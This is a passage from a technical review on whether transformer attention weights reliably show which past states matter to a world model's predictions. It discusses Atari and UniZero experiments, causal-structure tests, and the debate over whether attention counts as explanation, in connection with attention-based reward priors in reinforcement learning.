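Peaks in an attention map should be compared with what chance would produce. Suppose a map has ten rows and 20 steps, and we count a peak on any of five steps as matching "the launch". A peak at a random step would match a quarter of the time. If the rows were independent, at least one of the ten would match 94 per cent of the time. Real rows aren't independent, but without a calculation like this we can't tell whether a match is surprising.

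The Key-to-Door map can make early steps look important even if the model has no preference for them, because it draws the weights from all time steps on top of one another. A comparison with even attention would reveal this bias. If we count one item per step, perfectly even attention at step $t$ would put a weight of $1/t$ on each step so far. The highest line in the plot would then fall from 0.5 at step 2 to 0.05 at step 20. The key is in the first room, so this bias could make it look more important than it is to the model, but it can't explain the peak near the door.

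Another problem is that people usually decide which steps were critical after seeing the map. Verma and Metcalf define critical events loosely, as states that are enough to summarize a trajectory. If the weight had fallen on the landing, or on the moment when the rope came within reach, that could have counted as critical too. In a fair test, researchers would name the critical steps before looking at the weights, and would include trajectories where the event doesn't happen. For example, if the same early steps got just as much weight in episodes where the agent walked past the key, the model would be attending to the steps' position in the trajectory and not to the key.

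Even a map that passed these checks would leave the input unchanged, so it couldn't show whether the prediction depends on the launch.

Chen and colleagues did change the input, though crudely, by training Decision Transformer on four Atari games with only the current step. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player.

| Game | With history | Current step only |
|---|---|---|
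| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The history was 50 steps long in Pong and 30 in the other games. It made a large difference in Breakout and Pong, even though each step already contained several stacked frames that showed how the ball was moving. Chen and colleagues suggest that the older steps help the model identify which player it is imitating, since the training data came from many versions of an agent. If so, a step can be important because it identifies the player, even if it has no effect on the ball. A world model that predicts the next image might not need that step.

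### Forcing attention into a narrower range

Another way to study attention to older states is to restrict it and see whether the agent improves. De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, did this with UniZero, an agent that plans by searching through the predictions of a transformer world model. They argue that only a few steps in a trajectory matter, that ordinary attention spreads too evenly over the trajectory, and that an agent with little experience can't learn to pick out those steps.

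They tested two additions to the attention formula. The memory-length prior gives each head a learned span and sets the weights of all items further back to zero. The Gaussian prior gives each head a preferred distance $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$, both learned, and changes the score of the item at position $j$, seen from position $i$, to

$$z_{ij} - \frac{(i - j - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the ordinary score. At the start of training $\mu$ is 6 and $\sigma$ is 1. An item six positions back keeps its score, while an item three positions back loses 4.5, which multiplies its exponential by 0.011. With $\sigma = 3$ the factor would be 0.61.

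De Dios Allegue and colleagues tested on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that gives the agent only 100,000 steps of experience per game. They trained a separate model for each game and averaged the results over five random seeds. In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to human performance.

| Attention in UniZero | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.13 | 0.05 |
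| Memory-length prior | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian prior | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Both priors | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The Gaussian prior raised the mean score by 77 per cent. The paper reports that the prior beat ordinary attention in 19 of the 26 games, but its listed scores show a lead in 22, some by tiny margins. James Bond, Krull and Kung Fu Master account for about half of the gain in the mean. Even with the better attention pattern, UniZero scored well below MuZero, an older agent whose world model has no transformer and so no attention weights. MuZero had a mean of 0.44 in earlier runs with three seeds.

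De Dios Allegue and colleagues conclude that hard cut-offs hurt because they remove useful information, but the evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. The memory-length prior beat ordinary attention in 12 games, and its lower average comes mostly from Boxing, where it did much worse than random play. Without Boxing, both average about 0.13. The evidence against combining the priors is stronger, since the combination scored below ordinary attention in most games.

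In the same line of work, the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *Exploring Attention Mechanisms in Transformers for Data-Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (De Dios Allegue, 2025) reports results in Pong, where a player's score is the points won minus the points lost, from −21 to 21. The best Gaussian model raised the mean score from −14.53 to −6.86, so it still lost, but by about half as much. Because this was the best of several settings, it overstates the typical gain. The thesis also reports that a fixed window of recent steps can beat ordinary attention if its length suits the game. In the later paper, where the heads had to learn their own spans, the memory-length prior scored −19.6 in Pong, worse than the −14.5 for ordinary attention. Some spans had shrunk to almost nothing and others had grown far too long.

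A short memory should be enough in Pong. According to De Dios Allegue's thesis, the agent needs to know the heights of the two paddles, the ball's position and its vertical speed, and a few recent frames show all of these. Boxing requires a longer history, because the agent has to work out the opponent's strategy from earlier moves.

### What this implies for older states

If older states in Pong carry little information, any weight on them is at best unnecessary. An agent plays better when a prior moves its attention elsewhere, which suggests that ordinary training had left weight where it didn't help. This is a concern for reward priors, which would turn that leftover weight into reward. Hindsight PRIOR's world model also learns from an agent's limited experience, and it has no attention prior to move its attention away from irrelevant steps.

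However, neither the paper nor the thesis abstract reports how the weights of ordinary attention were distributed after training, and attention that starts out nearly even can become very uneven. The Gaussian prior could have helped by sharpening attention that was too even, by drawing weight away from an attention sink, or by leaving the model less to learn from scarce data. Measuring the weights before and after training would separate the first two explanations.

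The settings that worked also cast doubt on whether the prior found the important steps. In Pong, De Dios Allegue and colleagues started the preferred distance at 2, 6 or 10 positions and got mean scores of −6.9, −7.9 and −10.5, with standard errors of 1.0 to 1.8. Increasing the starting width from 1 to 3 had a larger effect, lowering the score from −7.9 to −15.1. In Ms. Pac-Man and James Bond, no starting distance was clearly best. When the distance started at 6 in Pong, it stayed close to 6 throughout training. If it also stays near its starting value in the other cases, models with quite different attention maps play about equally well, and the position of each map's peak mostly reflects the starting distance the designers chose.

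These experiments also cover only a short past. UniZero trained on ten-step sequences and played with four steps of context, so "older" here means a few steps back. Hindsight PRIOR divides reward over clips of 50 or 200 steps. A cut-off doesn't fully remove older states, because information from them can still reach UniZero's second layer through items inside the window. The score measures how well the whole agent plays, including its planning and policy, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the world model predicts better.

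## Tests in which the states that matter are known in advance

Researchers who write the rule that generates the data know which past steps cause the next one before they see an attention map. They train a transformer to predict the sequences without giving it the rule, then check whether its attention weights fall on the true causes.

Suppose a model has to predict a series $x$ from its own past and the past of three other series, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the rule is

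$$x_t = 0.8\,a_{t-1} - 0.5\,b_{t-3} + \text{noise}$$

If the model receives the last five values of each series, there are 20 candidates, two of which are causes. A readout (any method of extracting importance scores from a trained model) should rank these two above the other 18.

A wrong ranking can mean either that the model never learned the rule or that the readout doesn't show what it learned. Applying two readouts to the same model helps distinguish these cases. The tests contain no reward, so their results apply only to predictive importance.

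### Attention and relevance propagation on the same models

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, compared attention weights with relevance propagation as ways to recover known causes in time series. Their standard setting has ten series. Each series has about three causes among 50 candidates, which are the last five values of all ten series. They trained transformers with one or four layers to predict the next values, then extracted the causes by each method.

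The attention weights revealed "little information about the learned structure" in the four-layer models, but in the one-layer models they were much more accurate and agreed better with relevance propagation. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixing of information across layers. On nonlinear data and data with long delays, relevance propagation recovered the causes more accurately from deep models than from shallow ones. This is strong evidence against using attention weights to measure importance in deep models, because the models had learned information that the weights didn't show.

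Relevance propagation starts from a prediction and works backwards through the network. It divides each unit's share of the prediction among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, with special rules for attention and normalization layers. In the example, if $a_{t-1}$ is 2 and $b_{t-3}$ is 1, a model that has learned the rule predicts 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. The relevance scores are 1.6 for $a_{t-1}$, −0.5 for $b_{t-3}$ and 0 for everything else, and they add up to the prediction. Unlike attention weights, these scores reflect the value vectors, the residual connections and all later layers. Wang and colleagues drop the signs and average the scores over many samples.

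They justify this with a theorem about gradients. It says that a past value $x_j$ is a direct cause of the next value $y$ exactly when

$$H_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid \text{history})}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right] > 0$$

In words, a past value is a cause if and only if changing it slightly, with all other past values held fixed, changes the probabilities of the next value in at least some situations. If the noise in the example has a normal distribution with variance 1, $H$ is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for $a_{t-1}$, $0.5^2 = 0.25$ for $b_{t-3}$ and 0 for the rest. The theorem has four main assumptions:

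- Hidden influences don't create a dependence between the next value and past values that aren't its causes.
- Every cause acts with a delay of at least one step.
- The model's window reaches back far enough to include all causes.
- No two effects cancel each other exactly.

The proof also requires the past values to have a joint probability density over a box-shaped region, so it does not apply when one past value is an exact function of the others.

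The theorem is about the true probabilities and doesn't involve attention. It doesn't depend on transformers either, despite the paper's title. Wang and colleagues point out that any model that predicts well enough can be used. In their tests, a convolutional network, which has no attention weights, did about as well as the deep transformer in many settings.

### How good is the alternative?

The table shows how well relevance propagation recovered the known causes. For each series, Wang and colleagues picked the three candidates with the highest scores. Precision is the share of picks that are true causes, recall is the share of true causes that were picked, and F1 combines the two into a number between 0 and 1.

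| Simulated data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear effects, delays up to 5 steps | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Linear effects, delays up to 50 steps | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Linear effects, ten hidden series | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Effects computed by a small neural network, with added noise | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Curved effects that only rise or only fall | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
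| Linear effects, ten successive rules, a million samples | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Random guessing | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The linear results are better than they look, because precision can't exceed 0.91. Three picks for each of ten series make 30 picks, but the data contain only about 27 true causes. The picks included every true cause, even in the second row, where each series had 500 candidates.

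The selection rule alone also explains the drop in F1 with hidden series, which Wang and colleagues read as a sign that hidden variables lead the model to learn false links. With ten series hidden, only about 13 true causes remain among the visible series, so 30 picks can't have a precision above 0.44, which is what the model scored.

The other failures are real because recall also fell. With curved effects, the readout missed more than half of the causes. When the rule changed over time, more data helped only slowly. With ten successive rules, the F1 score rose from 0.20 with 50,000 samples to 0.25 with a million. In these settings, errors can occur because the model has not learned the rule, which no readout can correct.

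Relevance scores can also differ between two networks that compute the same function, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves for the rules in recent versions of relevance propagation. Wang and colleagues use rules of this kind in place of the gradients in their theorem. They checked the scores by shifting each input by one standard deviation and measuring how much the prediction changed. The two measures correlated strongly, and more so on linear data. *Transforming Causality* (2025) avoids these rules by raising and lowering each input slightly and taking the difference between the two forecasts.

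Wang and colleagues also tested a gradient-based readout on CausalTime, a benchmark of realistic generated time series with known links. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen true link ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the air quality, traffic and medical datasets, a one-layer, one-head transformer scored 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72, and a small network without attention scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87. The benchmark records which series influence each other but not the delay, so these scores can't show whether a model relies on the right past step.

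None of these tests measured everything a reward prior would need. The relevance scores are averages over a whole dataset, which suits a search for causes that always apply. Hindsight PRIOR needs weights for each clip, and the importance of a step can differ between clips.

### A first layer that learns the causal graph

In some tasks, attention weights match the true causes closely. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, studied sequences in which each position has at most one parent, an earlier position whose state determines the probabilities of the later position's state. For example, positions 2 and 3 might both depend on position 1, and position 4 on position 2. The parents are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities change, so the model has to estimate them from each sequence.

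Training a simplified two-layer transformer on this task provably makes the first layer attend from each position to its parent. In experiments with ten possible states and 20 positions, the learned attention parameters converged to the table of each position's parent.

In the proof, training favours the parent because, early on, the push towards attending to an earlier position grows with the information that position carries about the current one. Information can only be lost along a chain of causes, so a parent carries at least as much as a grandparent. Suppose every state is 0 or 1, each equally likely, and copies its parent with probability 0.9. The χ² mutual information, which is the measure used in the proof, is then 0.64 between a state and its parent and 0.41 between a state and its grandparent. If copying never failed, both figures would be 1, and nothing in the data would favour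 the parent.

Even with a perfect first layer, the result depends on which weights are read. In this task the next state depends only on the current state, which is at the last position. From that position, the second layer counts transitions much as the model of Edelman and colleagues does, so it attends to earlier steps that help estimate the probabilities but didn't cause the next state. The causal graph appears in the first-layer weights of the other positions, so Hindsight PRIOR, which reads only the last position's weights, would miss it.

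When a position had several parents, the trained models distributed the parents over different heads. Averaging the attention weights over heads would then identify the parents but not how much each one matters. In the example with $a$ and $b$, if one head attended only to $a_{t-1}$ and another only to $b_{t-3}$, both states would have an average weight of 0.5, although the effect of $a_{t-1}$ is 60 per cent larger.

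### Weights that express certainty

Nichani and colleagues kept the parents fixed throughout training. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, drew new parents for each input, gave the model several example sequences with those parents, and asked it to continue another one. After training, the second layer attended mainly to the true parents. Its weights came close to the probability, given the examples, that each earlier step is the parent:

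$$\alpha_{h'} \approx \frac{\prod_l \pi(x^l_h \mid x^l_{h'})}{\sum_{u} \prod_l \pi(x^l_h \mid x^l_{u})}$$

Here $x^l_h$ is the state at step $h$ in example $l$, $\pi$ gives the probability of one state following from another, and the sum runs over all steps $u$ before $h$. Suppose there are two candidates, and in every example the observed state has probability 0.9 if the first is the parent and 0.5 if the second is. The first candidate's weight is 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 after one example, 0.85 after three, and 0.997 after ten.

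The parent's influence on the next state stays the same throughout, and only the amount of evidence grows. An attention weight of 0.64 on a step here reflects the model's uncertainty about which step is the cause. A reward prior based on the weights would assign 64 per cent of the return to that step and the remaining 36 per cent to a step with no effect.

*Selective Induction Heads* (2025) constructs a transformer that makes a similar choice between possible delays. In one construction, the attention score for a delay is the total evidence for that delay minus the evidence for the others.

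Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with continuous states, which are more like a robot's joint angles. Attention still identified the parents well, but with few examples it fell short of the best possible inference. They also proved that the attention scores in their model can't represent the exact probabilities for continuous states, because a score is a product of two vectors and the correct formula also contains the squared length of the candidate parent's vector.

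### Cutting the link to the source

The evidence is stronger if researchers also remove the attention link to the known source. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this with sequences of nested brackets. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so one earlier position determines its correct type. Their models had two layers with one head each and were 98 to 100 per cent accurate on pairs at least ten positions apart.

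In the main set of models, the second layer put at least 98 per cent of its weight at closing brackets on the matching opener, compared with 1.3 per cent under even attention. When Sharma and colleagues cut that link in models trained on harder versions of the task, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Cutting a random link lowered it by 1.4 points, which is unsurprising because random links have almost no weight. Together, the two results show that weight and importance agree in this layer.

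The first layer spread its attention broadly. If its weights were even over 24 positions, averaging the two layers would give the opener (0.98 + 0.04)/2 = 0.51. The opener would still rank first, but almost half the weight would go to positions that don't determine the answer.

Sharma and colleagues found much the same in simple English sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject. Cutting the link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs, but not in the fourth, so that model probably had another way to get the answer. They caution that both tasks depend on retrieving one item, which may favour concentrated attention, and that larger models could behave differently.

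### The right place with the wrong amount

World models of cellular automata have to make predictions from histories in which many past steps look similar. A cellular automaton is a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and the number of its black neighbours. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, showed models eight frames of an 8 × 8 grid and asked for the next eight. When the rule is new, the model has to find an earlier cell with the same state and number of black neighbours and check what happened to it next.

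One of their transformers learned part of this procedure in a form visible in its attention weights. Its first attention layer linked each cell to the same cell one frame earlier, which connects a situation with its outcome. But the model's attention stayed too spread out when it had to retrieve the right situation. It completed 89 per cent of its eight-frame predictions without an error, and its mistakes were concentrated in situations that had occurred only once or twice.

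The eight frames contain 7 × 64 = 448 observed transitions. If only one matches the current situation, and its exponential in the softmax is 400 times that of each of the others, it gets a weight of 400/(400 + 447) = 0.47. The other 447 transitions together get more than half of the attention, although the matching one contains the whole answer. A clip in reinforcement learning has fewer items, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event among many ordinary steps.

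Position information also made a large difference. For one fixed rule, the Game of Life, a small transformer got 39 per cent of predictions right when it numbered the cells in a single line, and all of them right when it used separate row and column positions. Most errors with the single numbering were at the edges of the grid, where the rule treats opposite sides as neighbours but the numbering separates them.

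### How control tasks differ

None of these studies trained a model on a reinforcement learning agent's experience, so applying their results to reward priors requires checking whether the same conditions hold.

Hindsight PRIOR averages attention over layers, which is a problem because the true parents can appear in only one layer. Nichani and colleagues found them in the first layer and Wei and colleagues in the second, and in both cases the other layer served a different purpose. No fixed choice of layer would have worked for both. Verma and Metcalf's earlier method, PRIOR, avoids this problem because it uses a different world model with only one layer. Wang and colleagues found attention more accurate in one-layer models than in four-layer ones.

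Predictions in control tasks usually depend on only a few states and actions. In a robot simulator, they depend on the current state and action, but both are at the last step of the clip, where the world model can locate them from its position information. A task with a hidden key is more promising because the prediction at the door depends on one far earlier step, much as a closing bracket depends on its opener. Attention weights are probably most trustworthy in this kind of control task.

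Simulated robots differ most from the successful tests in how redundant their states are. Suppose an object moves at constant speed and each state contains its position $x_t$ and its velocity $v_t$, measured in distance per step. The next position equals both $x_t + v_t$ and $2x_t - x_{t-1}$, so a model can learn either formula and predict perfectly. The older state has no effect on the prediction under the first formula, but under the second, increasing $x_{t-1}$ by 1 lowers the prediction by 1. The theorem by Wang and colleagues excludes this case because $v_t$ is an exact function of the two positions. The proof by Nichani and colleagues also requires randomness, since every state must have some minimum probability of following every other. In a deterministic simulator, a readout can at best show which formula a particular model uses.

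The agent's behaviour can add redundancy. Once a policy almost always chooses the same action in a given state, a world model can infer the action from the state and needn't attend to the action. Random exploration early in training makes actions harder to predict from states, so the model's attention could shift as the policy improves.

Researchers could test the attention weights directly by adding a delay to the robot's controls. If every action took effect five steps later, and the agent chose some actions at random so the model couldn't infer them from the states, the action from five steps back would be a known cause of the next state. Researchers could then measure how much of Hindsight PRIOR's averaged attention falls on that action, and whether the peak in attention moves when they change the delay.

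## Attention against other importance scores and against removal

In most trained models, nobody knows in advance which past steps the predictions should depend on. Researchers can still compare the attention weights with other importance scores from the same model, or remove the items with large weights and measure what changes. Much of this work began with a 2019 dispute about text classifiers.

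### Gradients and deleted words

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. Their main model, a recurrent network, reads the text in both directions and turns each word into a vector that also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a last layer makes the prediction from that average, so each word has exactly one attention weight. Each state also has exactly one weight in PRIOR, Verma and Metcalf's 2022 method, because its world model has one layer and one head. Hindsight PRIOR averages the weights of several layers.

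They compared these weights with two other scores. One is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The other is the leave-one-out score, which measures how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two scores put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. A τ of 0.4 means the scores agree on the order of 70 per cent of word pairs. The table gives a range where the averages differed between the two classes.

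| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, each word read alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

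The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower in the recurrent model because its word vectors mix information from the whole text, while each weight is displayed in the attention map as if it applied to one word.

Some of the agreement in the simpler model is built in, though. If $h_t$ is the vector for word $t$ and the prediction is $\hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t)$, then with fixed weights

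$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_t} = \sigma' \; \alpha_t \; \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The attention weight is a factor of the gradient, so the two scores would correlate even if the weights were random. In the recurrent model, word $t$ also affects the vectors of other words, so its gradient is a sum of contributions scaled by the attention weights of all the words it affects.

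Gradients are not ground truth either, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. They report that gradient and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. That makes it less likely that the low agreement with attention is just noise, but both scores measure the effect of changing the input, so they could agree and still share the same faults.

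Another problem is that τ counts all pairs equally. The hospital notes have about 2,000 words each, and most pairs consist of two words that hardly matter. The attention weights could be right for the ten most important words and τ could still be low. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility. If so, a low τ would be somewhat less of a concern for a reward prior, which depends more on accurate large weights than on the order of the small ones.

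### Other weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained model fixed. In one test, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. In another, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The weights they found were often almost as different from the originals as possible.

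In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", and the alternative weights highlighted "was". The model's output was 0.01 with both sets of weights, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

The diabetes task was the exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the notes are very strong evidence. A rare key in a long corridor would be a similar case.

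These searches show that different weights can produce the same prediction, which also follows from the algebra of value vectors, but they don't show that the model could have produced the alternative weights itself. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) raises this as one of its main objections. The search adjusted each weight freely and solved a separate problem for every text. For an average IMDB review, which has 179 words, it could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output.

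### Removing the largest weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the attention weights of some items to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. They did this at the model's last attention layer, so the test measures how much the vectors entering that layer matter, not how much the original words do.

For a single removed item, the change in the layer's output is

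$$o' - o = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(o - v_t)$$

where $o$ is the original output and $v_t$ the item's vector. The first factor is 0.11 for a weight of 0.1, 1 for a weight of 0.5 and 9 for a weight of 0.9, so this test favours attention from the start. But if the item's vector equals the average, removing it changes nothing, however large its weight.

In Serrano and Smith's main models, the last layer attended to whole sentences, and texts averaged 4 to 16 sentences, depending on the dataset. They compared removing the sentence with the most attention to removing another sentence at random. In 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither removal changed the decision. In most of the others, the decision changed only when the top sentence was removed. The sentence with the most attention was therefore usually more influential than a random one, but the decision seldom depended on it.

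A model's confidence can fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing its decision, so counting changed decisions misses some effects. Serrano and Smith also measured the shift in the predicted probabilities. The sentence with the highest attention weight nearly always had a larger effect than the random sentence, or a nearly equal one. But even when its weight was 0.4 higher, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

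They then removed items in order of importance until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with a random order and with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

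The test counts the removals needed to change the current decision, which favors the gradient because it measures how strongly an item supports that decision. An attention weight has no sign, so an item can have a large weight because it is strong evidence for a different class, and removing it would make the current decision more secure. Serrano and Smith list their focus on the winning class as a limitation.

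In models without an encoder that mixes information, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and the decision changed after far fewer removals. These models were less accurate than models with one, scoring 46 per cent against 50 on the ten-class IMDB task and 73 against 75 on Yahoo questions. The recurrent encoders seem to have spread the evidence over many vectors, so that no single vector was essential. A world model with several layers also mixes its steps before the last attention layer, which suggests that its attention weights would behave more like those of the recurrent models.

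### Frozen weights and trained adversaries

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the low correlations but questioned what can be concluded from the alternative weights. To check whether the classifiers needed attention, they first retrained the recurrent model with every attention weight fixed at the same value. Its F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but by less than 0.01 on SST and on two news tasks, one of which was classifying text as about hockey or baseball. If a model works just as well with equal weights, shuffling its weights should have little effect.

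The hockey task also had the lowest correlations in the table, so those figures provide little evidence about attention that a model needs. The diabetes task is a better test because attention helped most there, and its correlations were still only 0.38 to 0.47.

Nobody has reported this check for Hindsight PRIOR. Verma and Metcalf's uniform ablation changed the reward targets but not the world model's attention. A world model trained with uniform attention might predict a simulated robot's next state just as well, because the current state and action contain nearly all the information needed.

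Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights hardly changed between runs on SST but varied a lot on notes without a diabetes diagnosis in the Diabetes dataset, so a search that finds very different weights there is less impressive than it looks. If a reward prior's weights also changed with the starting values, two runs would reward different steps for the same clip.

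Their strongest test passed the weights to a simpler model, which looks at each word separately and bases its prediction on an average that uses those weights. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores.

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
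| From a model trained to mislead | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple model performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. So the recurrent model's weights contain information about which words are useful, and even a model with no access to context can use that information.

The last row comes from an adversary, a complete model trained to copy the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. Its loss for each text was

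$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their weights. Unlike the earlier search, this has to produce different weights for all texts with one set of parameters. It succeeded on all four tasks. On IMDB, an adversary reached an F1 score of 0.906, and its weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69. So a model really can make the same predictions while attending to different words, even when it computes the weights itself.

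The adversaries' weights were poor guides on three of the tasks, which Wiegreffe and Pinter take as evidence that the original attention had learned something meaningful. The comparison on diabetes is not quite fair, because the adversary that supplied the weights was itself a worse model, with an F1 score of only 0.690, well below the original's. On IMDB, the adversary scored 0.905, about as high as the original, but the simple model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, far below its score with equal weights.

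The adversary's training loss partly causes this drop, because its KL term is largest when the adversary puts weight on words that the original almost ignored. If the original ignored uninformative words, the adversary will put weight on them. The result therefore confirms that the original weights favour useful words, but it doesn't show that the original model made its predictions because of those words.

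A reward prior also passes attention weights from one model to another, so this test is more relevant to it than the correlations are. The weights don't have to describe the world model's reasoning perfectly if they help the reward function. However, both classifiers predicted the same label, while in Hindsight PRIOR one model predicts states and the other predicts preferences. Weights that help with one task may not help with the other.

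### Information about the output

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) used mutual information to examine whether vectors with larger attention weights contain more information about the model's output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

For every text, they sorted the word vectors by attention weight. They pooled the top-ranked vectors of all texts, then the second-ranked ones, and so on. They grouped similar vectors into 50 to 200 clusters and estimated the mutual information between the cluster and the output separately for each rank. They then checked whether ranks with more attention had higher mutual information, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to the top ranks.

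The average τ was 0.80 for additive attention, which computes its scores with a small neural network, 0.74 for a deeper version of it, and 0.45 for dot-product attention, the closest of the three to a transformer's. The best combination, additive attention on a recurrent encoder, averaged 0.92. These figures are much higher than those of Jain and Wallace but measure something different, since they are averages over a whole test set and concern mixed vectors rather than words. Even when the average τ is high, the largest weight could still be on the wrong word in many individual texts.

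A past state can also contain information about the output without influencing it. Suppose the key appears twice in a world model's input, and the model uses only the later view to predict that the door will open. Both views contain the same information about the prediction, but removing the earlier one would leave the prediction unchanged.

Wen and colleagues repeated the analysis on adversaries like those of Wiegreffe and Pinter. The average τ fell by at most 0.09, and they conclude that attention is robust to manipulation. But the original and the adversary attend to different words, make nearly the same predictions, and both score well. A less favourable reading is therefore that the measure can't be used to determine which set of words is important.

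They also found that the order of the weights became unreliable when the weights were close together. Making the weights more uneven raised τ or left it unchanged in 85 of 99 models. If Hindsight PRIOR's weights are nearly even over a 50-step clip, small differences between them may be a poor guide to which states matter more.

### Deleting tokens from a language model's memory

While generating text, a transformer language model stores the key and value vectors of all past tokens in a cache, which can take up a lot of memory, so removing some of them is useful in practice. *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps the cache at a fixed size. It adds up the attention each token has received so far, keeps the tokens with the highest totals along with the most recent ones, and deletes the rest.

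Adding up attention favours early tokens. If every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, the first of 100 tokens accumulates 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 = 5.19, the fiftieth 0.71 and the last 0.01, even though no position gave one token more weight than another. Keeping recent tokens regardless of their totals prevents the worst consequence. Hindsight PRIOR avoids this bias because it uses only the last position's weights.

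If a model still writes well after losing most of its cache, the deleted tokens were dispensable as a group. This tells us little about the relative importance of the remaining tokens, since cache deletion keeps all of them. It also keeps attention sinks, which the model may need for reasons unrelated to their content. A reward prior has to divide the return among the important steps, and successful cache deletion is no evidence that the prior would divide it correctly.

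Another approach uses removal to teach a model how to read attention. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry call their method AT2. It gives each head a learned coefficient $w_h$ and scores an earlier token $t$ as

$$\text{score}_t = \sum_h w_h\, \alpha_{h,t}$$

Training removes parts of the input, measures how much less likely the model's actual output becomes, and fits the coefficients so that the scores predict these effects. After training, the scores can be computed from the attention weights without further removals.

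In an invented example, head A puts 0.8 of its attention on the first step and 0.1 on the key step, while head B puts 0 on the first step and 0.5 on the key step. Removing the first step has no effect, and removing the key step lowers the log-probability of the prediction by 2. Averaging the heads ranks the steps in the wrong order, with 0.4 for the first step and 0.3 for the key step. Multiplying head A's weights by 0 and head B's by 4, then adding them, gives scores of 0 and 2, which match the effects of removal.

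Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that need many removals for every output. This is good evidence that attention weights contain usable information about predictive importance. But AT2's coefficients have to come from removal experiments, and many attention maps simply average all heads equally, without this calibration. The same procedure would work for a world model. One could remove steps from a sample of clips, fit a coefficient for each layer and head, and use the resulting scores in place of Hindsight PRIOR's plain average.

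### Removing steps from a chain of reasoning

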